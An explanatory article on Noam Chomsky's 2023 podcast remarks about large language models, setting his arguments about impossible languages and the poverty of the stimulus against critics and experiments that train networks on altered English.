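# Noam Chomsky on Large Language Models in Conversation with Robinson Erhardt

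## The March 2023 conversation and its background

Noam Chomsky, the American linguist who founded generative grammar, discussed large language models with the podcast host Robinson Erhardt in an episode that Erhardt released on 23 March 2023. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. The episode, number 66 of *Robinson's Podcast*, is titled "History and Philosophy of Linguistics" and lasts 64 minutes. Most of it concerns topics much older than chatbots, and the part on language models takes less than three minutes. The episode came out during a short period when Chomsky was among the most prominent critics of the idea that people can learn anything about human language from such models.

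Chomsky, then 94, was professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and laureate professor at the University of Arizona. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists have argued over his account of language since the 1950s, and a wider public knows him for his political writing. His host, Robinson Erhardt, describes himself on *Robinson's Podcast* as a researcher in symbolic logic and the foundations of mathematics at Stanford University. The podcast was still new when Chomsky appeared on it. By the end of November 2026, it had 311 episodes and regularly covered AI.

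### Eleven chapters in 64 minutes

The episode notes, *Noam Chomsky* (Erhardt, 2023), divide the recording into eleven chapters and give the starting time of each. The chapter lengths below are calculated from those times.

| Starts at | Chapter | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | In This Episode… | 0:27 |
| 0:27 | Introduction | 8:05 |
| 8:32 | Noam's Entry into Linguistics | 2:31 |
| 11:03 | Ferdinand de Saussure and Twentieth Century Linguistics | 12:01 |
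| 23:04 | The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis | 2:56 |
| 26:00 | Thoughts on Language and Behaviorism | 9:24 |
| 35:24 | Innateness Hypotheses in Linguistics | 6:36 |
| 42:00 | Innateness and Universal Grammar | 4:02 |
| 46:02 | Limitations of Large Language Models | 2:40 |
| 48:42 | Impossible Languages and What Linguists Study | 11:28 |
| 1:00:10 | Historical Shifts in Linguistics | about 4 minutes |

The longest chapter is about Saussure, the Swiss linguist whose lectures, which colleagues published in 1916 after his death, set the terms for much of twentieth-century linguistics. The next three minutes cover the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that the language people speak shapes how they think. The conversation then spends nine minutes on behaviorism, the school of psychology that explained behavior, including speech, as the result of outside training. Two chapters totaling ten and a half minutes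 discuss innateness, or what a child brings to language before hearing any. The chapter on language models lasts 2 minutes and 40 seconds, about 4 percent of the episode. The next chapter, on impossible languages, is more than four times as long. An impossible language is an invented language with rules that no human language has, and Chomsky holds that people cannot learn one in the normal way.

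The position of the chapter on language models probably matters more than its brevity. It falls between a chapter on innateness, which is about what a child starts with, and one on impossible languages, which is about what that starting point rules out. The question about language models was therefore very likely whether a machine that learns from text has any such starting point. This is an inference from chapter titles, but Erhardt's summary of the topic suggests the same reading, since he wrote of "the current limitations of large language models for studying human linguistic faculties".

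This is much narrower than a judgment of what the models can do. Someone can accept that a model writes good English and translates well, and still doubt its value for learning about people. A pocket calculator divides correctly, but studying it won't show how a ten-year-old does long division. Erhardt's word "current" is also milder than the language in a guest essay that Chomsky had co-written for the New York Times two weeks earlier. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) described such programs as "stuck in a prehuman or nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution", which Fortune (2023) quoted in its report the same day.

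Erhardt's notes list the subjects discussed, their order and their length, but include no transcript, so it is unclear what Chomsky said in those 160 seconds. He may have spoken of plagiarism, for instance, as he did in another interview that formed the basis of The Decoder's *ChatGPT is "high-tech plagiarism" for lazy learners, says Noam Chomsky*, or he may have dismissed the models as mere engineering. *Interview with Noam Chomsky on the beginnings of generative grammar* (McElvenny, 2022) is a partial substitute for the historical half of the program. It is the transcript of a conversation Chomsky had a year earlier with James McElvenny, a historian of linguistics, about the origins of Chomsky's field.

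### Generative grammar

When Chomsky was a student, many American linguists treated a language as a body of recorded speech to sort. His doctoral adviser, Zellig Harris of the University of Pennsylvania, developed procedures for finding a language's units by grouping forms that appear in the same contexts. Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957) set a different task. Its first chapter opens by defining syntax as the study of "the principles and processes by which sentences are constructed". Robert Freidin, a Princeton linguist, calls that sentence the "heart and soul" of the research program in his introduction to *Noam Chomsky's UCLA Lectures*. Any collection of sentences is finite, but speakers constantly produce and understand sentences that nobody has uttered before, so Chomsky set out to describe the system in the speaker's mind that generates them.

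Generative grammar is the programme of writing that system down as explicit rules. A toy version needs only three rules. A sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase. A noun phrase consists of "the" and a noun, optionally followed by "that" and a verb phrase. With the nouns "dog", "cat" and "rat" and the verbs "chased" and "saw", these rules produce "the dog chased the cat", "the dog chased the cat that saw the rat", and so on without end, because a noun phrase can contain a verb phrase, which contains another noun phrase. They never produce "dog the cat chased the". Real grammars are far more intricate, and Chomsky has rebuilt his own several times, always aiming for a finite device that separates the sentences of a language from other strings of words and gives each sentence a structure, without relying on the reader's common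 sense.

Grammar in this sense is independent of meaning, and Chomsky thought it was independent of frequency too. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers accept it as well formed, though it makes no sense, and they reject the same words in reverse order. Presumably neither string had occurred in English before 1957, and Chomsky concluded that statistics about what people say could not be used to distinguish them. That is right for a simple count of sentences, but it does not follow for a model that generalizes from particular words to kinds of words, since adjectives before nouns and adverbs after verbs are common in English. Modern language models generalize in roughly this way, so the 1957 example is not enough to dismiss them.

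In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky also distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" is a grammatical English sentence meaning that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died, but hardly anyone can follow it at first hearing. Generative linguists attribute the difficulty to memory and still count the sentence as part of what English speakers know. The distinction matters for language models because the text they are trained on is a record of performance, including its errors. A model might predict that text very well without having anything like a speaker's competence, or predicting it that well might require something close to that competence. Much of the later dispute is about which of these is true and how anyone could tell.

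Universal grammar is Chomsky's explanation of where competence comes from. In Sozai's *noam chomsky on universal grammar and the genetics of language with captioning*, an undated transcript, he complains of "a lot of confusion" about the term and defines it as "the theory of the genetic component of the language faculty". Linguists also use the name for the component itself, the innate capacity that lets children learn human languages and limits which languages they can learn. The term does not mean a list of features that all the world's languages share, although both critics and admirers often take it that way.

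The main argument for such a capacity is the poverty of the stimulus: children know more about their language than the speech they hear could teach them without innate help. The standard example concerns yes-or-no questions. A child who hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" could conclude that English speakers form a question by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule turns "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?", a mistake children hardly ever make. They move the "is" of the main clause, which means they treat the sentence as phrases inside phrases, not as a row of words. If they seldom hear the sentences that would decide between the two rules, the preference must have some other source. The argument depends heavily on this condition, and critics have disputed both how rare such sentences are and whether other evidence in ordinary speech could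 teach children the same rule.

### The attack on behaviorism

Behaviorists saw no need for an endowment of this kind. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated speech much as he treated a rat pressing a lever, as a response that a stimulus prompts and a reward makes more likely next time. Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and first criticized its vocabulary. In a laboratory, the stimulus is a light or a tone that the experimenter controls. He objected that with speech, the psychologist can name the stimulus only after hearing the response. A person looking at a painting may say "Dutch", or that it clashes with the wallpaper, or that it hangs too low. Skinner would have to trace each remark to a different property of the picture, which Chomsky argued explains nothing. Chomsky also noted that children learn a complicated grammar quickly, mostly without deliberate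 teaching, and he took this as a sign that people are specially equipped to learn it.

The review did lasting damage to behaviorism. *Verbal Behavior Reconsidered*, a piece from the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), whose members work in Skinner's tradition, says that many cognitive scientists took the review for the "death knell of behaviorism" and that mainstream psychology then dropped its behaviorist commitments almost entirely. Experimenters became free to talk about rules and representations in the mind, and for decades explaining language purely through training looked like a dead end. Language models, which rely entirely on training, reopened the question.

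### How developers train a language model

The network inside a system like ChatGPT is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A training program compares this forecast with the token that did come next, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token likelier. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The quantity it drives down is the model's average error over a text of N tokens:

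L = −(1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token at position t, given all the tokens before it. Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text, is e raised to the power L, with L computed using natural logarithms. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. To produce text, the system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further on answers that people had written or ranked, which accounts for much of the way it converses.

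Training a network to predict words favors learning nouns, clauses and verb agreement, even though nobody programs them in. After "the keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" is likelier than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular, so a network that reliably gets the verb right must register something like the subject of the sentence. But the training favors any regularity that lowers the prediction error, including regularities that human languages never use, which is why Chomsky's interest in impossible languages is relevant here.

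The general idea is older than neural networks of this size. *Bing gets weird — and (maybe) why*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, places ChatGPT in an old tradition of seeking the properties of language by mathematically analyzing very large amounts of text. According to the post, earlier scholars had the right idea but underestimated the scale, and ChatGPT shows how "quantity can turn into quality".

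The 1959 review's complaint about vocabulary no longer applies. "Training" is not a metaphor when the whole procedure can be written as a formula, and a network has a great deal of internal structure, which Skinner tried to do without. The review's point about children has held up better. Language Log's post accepts that they manage with training data "many orders of magnitude smaller". A gap of that size is strong evidence that the models do not learn English the way children do. It is weaker evidence for universal grammar, because children also differ from the models in other ways. The same post mentions innate assumptions, additional senses and active participation in learning as things that might let a machine learn from less data.

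### From ChatGPT to the episode

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The introduction to an interview on Chomsky's site, chomsky.info (2023), repeats the company's description of a chatbot that could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and adds that OpenAI listed serious limitations. The program's fluency surprised even specialists. Christopher Manning, who builds computer models of language at Stanford, said on Stanford Engineering's *The future of computational linguistics* that language models could once hardly produce a coherent sentence, and that suddenly ChatGPT was writing five-paragraph stories and mathematical proofs in rhyming verse.

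Chomsky discussed the subject several times that winter and spring. On 27 February 2023 he recorded *Noam Chomsky on Language, Left Libertarianism, and Progress*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked him, among other topics, about the physicist Stephen Wolfram's views on language models. The New York Times essay followed on 8 March. Chomsky wrote it with Ian Roberts, also a professor of linguistics, and Jeffrey Watumull, a director of artificial intelligence at a technology company. In it, they denied that language models reason or use language as people do. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Erhardt's episode came out nine days later. His notes don't include a recording date, so it is uncertain whether Chomsky had GPT-4 in mind, or whether the essay had already been published when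 the two men talked.

In June 2023, about three months after the episode, Chomsky had a massive stroke. His wife, Valeria Chomsky, confirmed the stroke a year later, when he was in a hospital in São Paulo, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2024). His spoken remarks on ChatGPT therefore appear to date from the first seven months after its release, and the conversation with Erhardt took place in the second half of that period.

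## Why Chomsky says language models reveal nothing about human language

Chomsky made the same case in five other interviews between 2019 and May 2023, so its outline is clear even without a transcript of Erhardt's episode. It has four steps:

1. Science seeks an explanation, while engineering seeks a useful product. Chomsky drew this line in 2019 in a conversation with the podcast host Lex Fridman, *Deep Learning is Useful but It Doesn't Tell You Anything*.
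2. A child learns a language from little data, while a model needs vast amounts. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, their New York Times essay, wrote that a child develops a grammar "speedily from minuscule data".
3. A system that learns impossible languages as readily as possible ones cannot explain why human languages are as they are. On Conversations with Tyler, Chomsky compared language models to a periodic table that listed every element and every impossible element without telling them apart.
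4. The success of the models is therefore no evidence about the human mind. Polychroniou (2023), in *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*, quotes him as saying that they "cannot tell us anything about language, learning, or other aspects of cognition".

Chomsky's distinction between science and engineering is a claim about what counts as science, and no experiment could refute it. His claim about impossible languages is mostly empirical. It would be false if networks learned human languages faster, or from less text, than invented languages that people can't learn. It also assumes that there are languages people can't learn, which needs its own evidence from people. Finally, it assumes that a theory of human language must distinguish the languages people can have from the ones they can't.

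Chomsky claims that an untrained network, given its training procedure, would learn an impossible language as easily as English. The untrained network and that procedure together are the counterpart of a newborn child. A model already trained on English resembles an adult speaker in that it predicts English well and scrambled English badly.

The argument from the gap in data doesn't depend on these premises, but Chomsky gave it less weight. In an email interview (Mirfakhraie 2023, *ChatGPT and human intelligence*), he called the gap the "minor flaw" and the models' indifference to impossible languages the "major flaw". This ranking makes sense because a better training method might close the gap, whereas he told Polychroniou that the major flaw was "a property of the design" and that no later innovation in this kind of AI could overcome it. His case therefore rests mostly on the claim that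 the models are indifferent to impossible languages, which experimenters can test.

### The podcast, the essay and the falling apple

Chomsky and colleagues contrast people, whose universal grammar limits the languages they can learn, with programs that learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Chomsky had already said much the same to Cowen. Erhardt's chapter on language models falls between the topics of innateness and impossible languages, and Chomsky very probably made the argument to him too.

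None of Erhardt's chapter titles matches the rest of the essay, such as its account of explanation, its example about a stubborn man called John or its moral criticism of ChatGPT. Some of that may not be Chomsky's own work, since he told Polychroniou that Watumull was the "actual author" and that the other two named authors were consultants who agreed with the article.

A falling apple illustrates how explanation differs from description and prediction. "The apple falls" is a description. "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause and covers other cases: any such object would fall because of gravity, and without gravity the apple would not have fallen. Chomsky and colleagues hold that machine learning only describes and predicts, because it posits no causes or laws. They call successful prediction without explanation "pseudoscience". Following the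 philosopher Karl Popper, they also deny that scientists seek the most probable theory. Aristotle's idea that apples fall because the earth is their natural place leaves unexplained why the earth is their natural place. Einstein's idea that mass bends space-time was far less likely on its face, but it explains why apples fall.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, give an example closer to language. A model may correctly prefer "she walks" to "she walk". A theory that agreement depends on sentence structure covers that case and also predicts that no language has verbs that always agree with the third noun in the sentence. Linguists can test this prediction by looking for such a language.

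The apple example, however, mixes the complaint that a program can't explain why apples fall with the complaint that a program isn't an explanation of how people speak. Only the second matters to linguistics, because researchers can learn from something that can't explain anything itself. Geneticists, for example, learned a great deal about heredity from fruit flies.

### Engineering and science, from 2019 to 2023

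In *Deep Learning is Useful but It Doesn't Tell You Anything*, Chomsky told Fridman that he used Google's translator and found it useful, "like a bulldozer". His answer on what such programs reveal about human language was "Zero. Nothing."

Chomsky's first reason was about method. Engineers judge a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, by how many sentences it gets right in a large body of text, such as the Wall Street Journal. Chomsky compared each sentence to an experiment run for no purpose. He said a chemistry student who proposed to mix things at random and see what happened would be "laughed out of the department", because scientists look for the critical experiment that answers a theoretical question. He then gave an example of an impossible language, in which speakers interpret words by how close together they appear in a sentence, and predicted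 that it would be much easier for deep learning than a real language.

In the spring of 2023 he was less willing to call language models useful. On Practical Wisdom's *ChatGPT, Universal Grammar and the Human Mind*, recorded after the essay appeared, he said that ChatGPT might have some use or might not, and that "simulation is not explanation". He compared asking whether it thinks to asking whether submarines swim. By May he was listing useful products again, and his examples to Polychroniou included live transcription and help with protein folding. He also conceded that engineering and science have "no sharp boundary", and recalled that Alan Turing, Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky had seen early AI as a science. He illustrated what he thought had gone wrong since then with an invented enthusiast called Tom Jones, who tells biologists studying insect navigation that airline pilots have already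 solved their problem.

Chomsky kept his verdict that language models reveal "nothing" about human language, and he kept the test of impossible languages, but he grew more confident. In 2019 he told Fridman that the workings of neural networks were "pretty opaque", which made it hard to prove a theorem about what they can and can't do. In 2023 he said they fail in principle, and supported this with analogies instead of a theorem.

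Chomsky expected language models to keep improving, so a more capable chatbot would not refute his argument. He told Polychroniou that programs would "definitely" surpass human performance in some tasks, as calculators already had, and that more data and parameters would improve the simulation.

### How much a child has to go on

The contrast between children and models is the poverty of the stimulus argument applied to machines. Kodner and colleagues estimate that a child hears at most about ten million words a year. Most three-year-olds have a vocabulary of under a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the language around them. OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a child 30,000 years to hear at ten million a year.

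Chomsky told Mirfakhraie that a child's useful evidence is even sparser, citing statistical work by the linguist Charles Yang. The evidence is sparse because word use follows Zipf's law. A few words make up much of what people say, while most words are rare, so a child seldom or never hears most possible combinations of words.

One premise of the argument, according to Hao (2025) in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, is that a learner who relies on data can't learn anything for which the crucial evidence is missing. Language models look like a counterexample, and the psychologist Steven Piantadosi used them as one in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), pointing out that nobody built the proposed innate principles into them. He asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in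 the rain" into a question, and it correctly moved the second "is".

That example shows that a network can form such questions without a built-in grammar, but not that a child's data would be enough, since ChatGPT was trained on far more language than any child hears. Piantadosi accepts that the gap is at least a few thousandfold, but suspects that models need most of the text to learn about the world rather than grammar. Researchers can test this by training models on less text.

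Kodner and colleagues answer that it is mathematically impossible for any method to learn every computable pattern from arbitrary examples with a realistic amount of time and data, so something has to narrow the range of patterns a learner considers. If engineers get networks to learn from only as much language as a child receives, it will be because they built in suitable biases, and Kodner and colleagues ask what those would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar".

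This makes the term too broad. As Piantadosi replies in a postscript, the dispute is over whether the biases are innate, specific to language and of the form that Chomsky's tradition describes. A general preference for simple patterns would help with language and with much else. Chomsky sometimes uses the broad sense himself. On Practical Wisdom he said that everybody who thinks about it believes in universal grammar, because an infant picks language out of the surrounding noise and a chimpanzee doesn't. He is surely right in that sense, but that sense of the term doesn't specify which languages people can't learn. Hao goes further and doubts that learning from data and innate preparation are real alternatives, since every learner, child or network, needs both.

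### Piantadosi and the critics

Piantadosi's larger claim is that a trained language model is itself a scientific theory of language. He illustrates it with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist writes one equation that covers both:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

Here r is the distance and α is an adjustable parameter. If measurements fit best with α near 1, gravity weakens in proportion to distance, and if they fit best with α near 0, it weakens in proportion to the square of the distance. Fitting α therefore selects between two theories. Piantadosi argues that training a language model does the same across an enormous space of possible theories.

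Kodner and colleagues object that the physicist already had both theories and knew what each value of α would mean. They add that neural networks can predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, a problem that no general formula solves, yet nobody proposes to replace Newton's laws with the network. This objection seems right. Piantadosi himself writes that "we don't deeply understand" how the models' internal representations work. A theory that nobody can extract from a model's parameters may predict very well, but linguists can't yet use it to explain why one sentence is good and another bad.

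Piantadosi makes a better point about comparing models. Researchers can remove a component from a network, or swap one design for another, and see which abilities disappear. A network that learns nested phrases without a built-in rule for them shows that learning them doesn't require one. Researchers can find out what learning requires in this way without treating the network as a theory.

In *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (2023), the linguist Roni Katzir proposes a stricter test than fluency. Katzir argues that a model of human learning should make the same distinctions people do after receiving the same amount of language. English speakers accept "the book that Mary bought and John read" but reject "the book that Mary bought and John read the newspaper", because a gap after "bought" requires a matching gap in the other half. In April 2023, GPT-4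 chose the bad sentence in a pair of this kind, and Katzir reports that four other models had failed on the same pattern. All had been trained on much more language than a child receives. Katzir adds that a larger model's success would not change the conclusion, since the test is about what can be learned from as much language as a child receives.

Piantadosi dismisses language models' individual failures as anecdotes until rival theories are given the same tests. He complains that generative linguists seldom build working systems that could be tested this way. That is a fair criticism of the field, but it doesn't make GPT-4 a good model of a child.

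Another of Katzir's arguments applies less well to newer systems. People can often work out a nested sentence like the one about the rat, the cat and the dog if they have more time. Katzir held that extra time didn't help ChatGPT, and concluded that its mistakes showed faulty knowledge. Many newer systems write out intermediate steps before answering, which often corrects their errors.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone knows which languages are impossible. Katzir gives the example of an invented word, "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" is true exactly when there are more boys than smokers. No known language has a word like "every" or "some" with that meaning, although the idea is easy to grasp and the verb "outnumber" expresses it. Piantadosi answers that studies of whether children can learn such words have had mixed results, and that more general principles may explain why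 languages lack them.

Chomsky thought this kind of doubt was unscientific. He told Polychroniou that physicists trust the laws of motion without observing every moving object, and that whoever proposes a theory has to show that it fails for impossible languages. He is right that linguists needn't check every language. But a pattern's absence from all known languages doesn't alone show that children couldn't learn it, because the pattern may be missing through historical accident or because it is awkward to use.

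Kodner and colleagues defend Chomsky's field but weaken his claim about impossible languages. They insist, against Piantadosi, that neural networks are not blank slates. They cite an experiment in which networks saw examples that fitted two rules, one based on nested structure and the other on linear order. Some designs settled on the first rule and others on the second. If networks have preferences like these, researchers can't tell from the general design alone whether they will learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and have to measure it.

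### Learning from a machine built for something else

Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both Chomsky's dismissal and the idea that the models make linguistic theory obsolete. They say language models are "not a complete theory of language" but are very informative about it. Their best evidence that a system built for a practical purpose can help explain the brain comes from research on vision. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that neurons in an early stage of visual processing respond to edges. In 2012, engineers built AlexNet, a network for sorting photographs. Researchers later found that a network of this type, trained to recognize objects, developed edge detectors in its early layers and, in later layers, responses like those in later stages of the primate visual system.

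Their explanation is that a hard problem with many constraints has few good solutions, so a brain and a network that both solve it may well arrive at similar ones. This could also be true of language, but the case is weaker. No other animal has language, so neuroscientists can't make the detailed recordings they make in monkeys, and the models still need far more words than children do. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge both problems. They add that attempts to build grammatical structure into networks have helped somewhat but haven't come close to closing the data gap.

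They also give the example of the steam engine. Sadi Carnot studied it in 1824 to understand a practical machine, and his work led to the concept of entropy, now part of basic physics. This example is compatible with Chomsky's distinction between the aims of science and engineering, but it refutes the inference that a product of engineering can teach scientists nothing.

Chomsky's argument requires that networks learn impossible languages as easily as English, not just that they can learn both. Futrell and Mahowald's account of learning suggests why the difficulty might differ. Statisticians used to expect that a network large enough to memorize its training examples would do badly on new ones, but very large networks often do better on new examples than smaller ones. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to a soft preference for simple patterns, which guides a network that could in principle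 represent almost anything. Such a network might be able to learn an impossible language, but with more difficulty than English. They cite experiments in which networks learned English faster than unnatural variants of it.

Elena Callegari and Annika Simonsen of the University of Iceland argue in *Rethinking Linguistic Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) that linguists designed their traditional tests to probe human competence, and that the results don't carry over to systems that acquire language by other means. Birds and airplanes both fly, but by different mechanisms. Tests of performance can still measure what a model does.

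A model's score on a grammar test, high or low, doesn't show whether it has a speaker's competence or a defective version of it. But linguists can't observe human competence directly either. They infer it from judgments and behavior under controlled conditions, and Futrell and Mahowald argue that researchers can do the same with a network. Researchers can also change a network's internal states and see how its output changes, which they can rarely do with a person. The warning is a good reason to distrust a single test score, but it doesn't rule out learning about a network's knowledge in these other ways.

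### "Nothing", or "not a theory by itself"?

If networks learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and a theory of human language must tell the two apart, then a network is not by itself a theory of human language. Chomsky's conclusion that language models reveal nothing about human language needs a further premise, that only a theory of something can teach anyone about it. But scientists also learn from instruments, model organisms and simulations that turn out wrong.

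Chomsky didn't hold to that premise. When Fridman asked whether neural networks might help the science of language, he answered, "It's possible", and said that they might find patterns nobody had noticed. In *Deep Learning is Useful but It Doesn't Tell You Anything*, he compared this to studying a language whose speakers have all died, which he called "a serious study". Linguists would much prefer living speakers, with whom they can do critical experiments, but they can still learn from the written records.

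He made a smaller concession to Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. Stephen Wolfram had argued that the models could not succeed as they do unless language had an underlying structure for them to pick up. Chomsky called this "partly true but partly misleading", without saying which part was true. Futrell and Mahowald explain the idea with a fraction. Written as a decimal, 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, and anyone who notices the repeating 144 can give the millionth digit without working out the digits before it. If a model can predict new text well, the text must likewise contain regularities that allow a shorter description. Those regularities are a fact about language, even if people's minds represent them in a completely different way.

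Chomsky's premises therefore support the conclusion that a language model is not by itself a theory of language. The gap in data and the difficulty of interpreting the networks also support it. The stronger claim, that the models fail in principle, depends on their learning possible and impossible languages equally well. Chomsky treated this as obvious and cited no experiment for it in these interviews.

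## Experiments on possible and impossible languages

Chomsky assumes that there are languages people can't learn. The evidence for this comes from small studies of adults and is less clear than he suggests.

### People learning impossible rules

In *Broca's area and the language instinct* (2003), Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and colleagues scanned the brains of German speakers who were learning rules of Italian or Japanese grammar. The participants also learned invented rules that used the same vocabulary but broke the principles of universal grammar. One of these made a sentence negative by putting the word for "no" after its third word, whatever that word was. As the participants learned, activity in Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe important for language, increased for the real rules but not for the invented ones.

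*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a defense of Chomsky's position, cites this result as evidence that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages and that language models don't. But the participants learned the invented rules too. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) point out in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to critics, that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as fast and accurately as the real one. The scans suggest that adults use different mental resources for the two kinds of rule, but they don't show that adults can't learn the impossible kind.

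Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli worked with a man who seemed to have fewer of those other resources. Christopher, then 31, lived in an institution because he couldn't look after himself. He scored between 40 and 75 on tests of nonverbal intelligence, but he could translate from about sixteen languages. In *Learning the impossible*, Smith, Tsimpli and Ouhalla (1993) describe teaching him an invented language called Epun, mostly in writing, in roughly monthly sessions over nine months. They gave the same material to four first-year linguistics students. They expected the students to use general intelligence to solve the impossible rules as puzzles, and Christopher to get stuck.

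Some of the results fit. Epun negates a sentence by moving the verb in front of the subject, with no word for "not", and it puts the object first in past-tense sentences. The students made no mistakes with negation, and only one of them made many with the past tense. Christopher slowly improved on negation but not on the past tense. In the first set of sentences he translated into Epun, he got the word order wrong in all six past-tense sentences with objects, and in the next set he got no past-tense sentence right.

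Neither Christopher nor the students worked out the counting rule in Epun, an invented language that emphasizes a sentence by attaching "nog" to its third word. The students kept looking for a type of word or phrase that "nog" belonged to. Smith and colleagues suspect that people without training in linguistics might have done better, because they would have been readier to try counting. Unexpectedly, Christopher did learn a supposedly impossible pattern in which verbs after "she and I" take the ending for a group of women that doesn't include the speaker. He even extended it to "he and I", while three of the four students replaced it with the ordinary ending for "we".

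Smith and colleagues acknowledge that four students are too few for statistics. The students' failure with "nog" does suggest that people don't naturally look for counting rules in a language. But Musso's participants learned rules of that kind, so the difficulty may depend heavily on how the experimenter teaches the rules. The decisive experiment would be to raise children on an impossible language alone, which *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) calls "deeply unethical". Researchers can train a network this way without the same ethical objection.

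### Teaching GPT-2 altered English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained networks from scratch on English and on twelve impossible versions of it. Their co-authors included Futrell, Mahowald and Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had appeared on Erhardt's podcast about six weeks after Chomsky. The networks used the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They were trained on the BabyLM collection, about 100 million words of conversation, subtitles, books and simple encyclopedia articles, meant to approximate the language available to a child.

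A program altered every sentence by a rule from one of three families:

- **Shuffled.** One version puts the tokens of each sentence in random order. Three use a fixed rearrangement for each sentence length, so that all ten-token sentences, for example, change in the same way. Three more shuffle tokens only within windows of three, five or ten, and the last puts every other token first and the rest after them.
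- **Reversed.** The program reverses either the whole sentence or the part after a randomly placed marker.
- **Counting.** The verb's ending appears four tokens, or four words, after the verb.

Each family has a control version that stays close to normal English and contains the same extra markers, if there are any.

The counting family is the closest to what linguists usually mean by an impossible rule. In the control version, the verb's ending becomes a separate marker right after the verb, S for a singular subject and P for a plural one, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The four-word version moves the marker four words past the verb, giving "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", so a learner has to remember whether the subject was singular while counting the words. The four-token version is even stranger because GPT-2 splits "bookshelf"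 into pieces, and the marker lands inside the word, after "books".

Kallini and colleagues first compared perplexities. A model's perplexity on a text of N tokens is the Nth root of 1/P, where P is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that came next. If a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If a second model, trained on an altered language, gives the four tokens of the altered sentence probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/16, the product is 1/4,096 and the perplexity is 8, so the second model predicts its text less well.

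They trained five networks on each language and tested them on 10,000 sentences. After about 500 training steps, the networks trained on normal English had clearly lower perplexity than those trained on shuffled English. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed rearrangements and then the windows, and smaller windows gave lower perplexity than larger ones. The reversed versions were much closer to their control, and the counting versions differed only minimally from theirs.

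The result for random shuffling means little. Ten different words can stand in 3,628,800 orders, and no learner, human or machine, could predict which one a random shuffle will produce. *Large language models are not about natural language* objects that randomly shuffled text is not a language at all, impossible or otherwise. The fixed rearrangements are a better test because the original order can be recovered. But the rearrangement depends on the sentence's length, which a model reading from left to right doesn't know until the end.

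Perplexity is also a poor measure for the counting rules, since one misplaced marker hardly changes the average over a sentence. Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the marker's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5 bits. Throughout training, the marker's surprisal at its correct position was lowest in the control language, higher under the four-token rule, and highest under the four-word rule, presumably because the network processes tokens rather than words.

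The networks did learn the counting rules, but less well. To see how, Kallini and colleagues ran each network on the beginning of a sentence, once with a singular subject and once with a plural one, then copied an internal state from the plural run into the singular run. If the network then gave the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one, that state carried the information about number. In all three languages of the family, the information was at the subject's position in the early layers and then moved to the position just before the marker. The control networks reached nearly 100 percent on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others.

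Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones is therefore false for this network and these languages. Kallini and colleagues attribute the difference to information locality, which means that words that help predict each other tend to appear close together. A network that learns by predicting the next token learns short-range patterns most easily, and human languages have many of them.

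### Counting, distance and phrases

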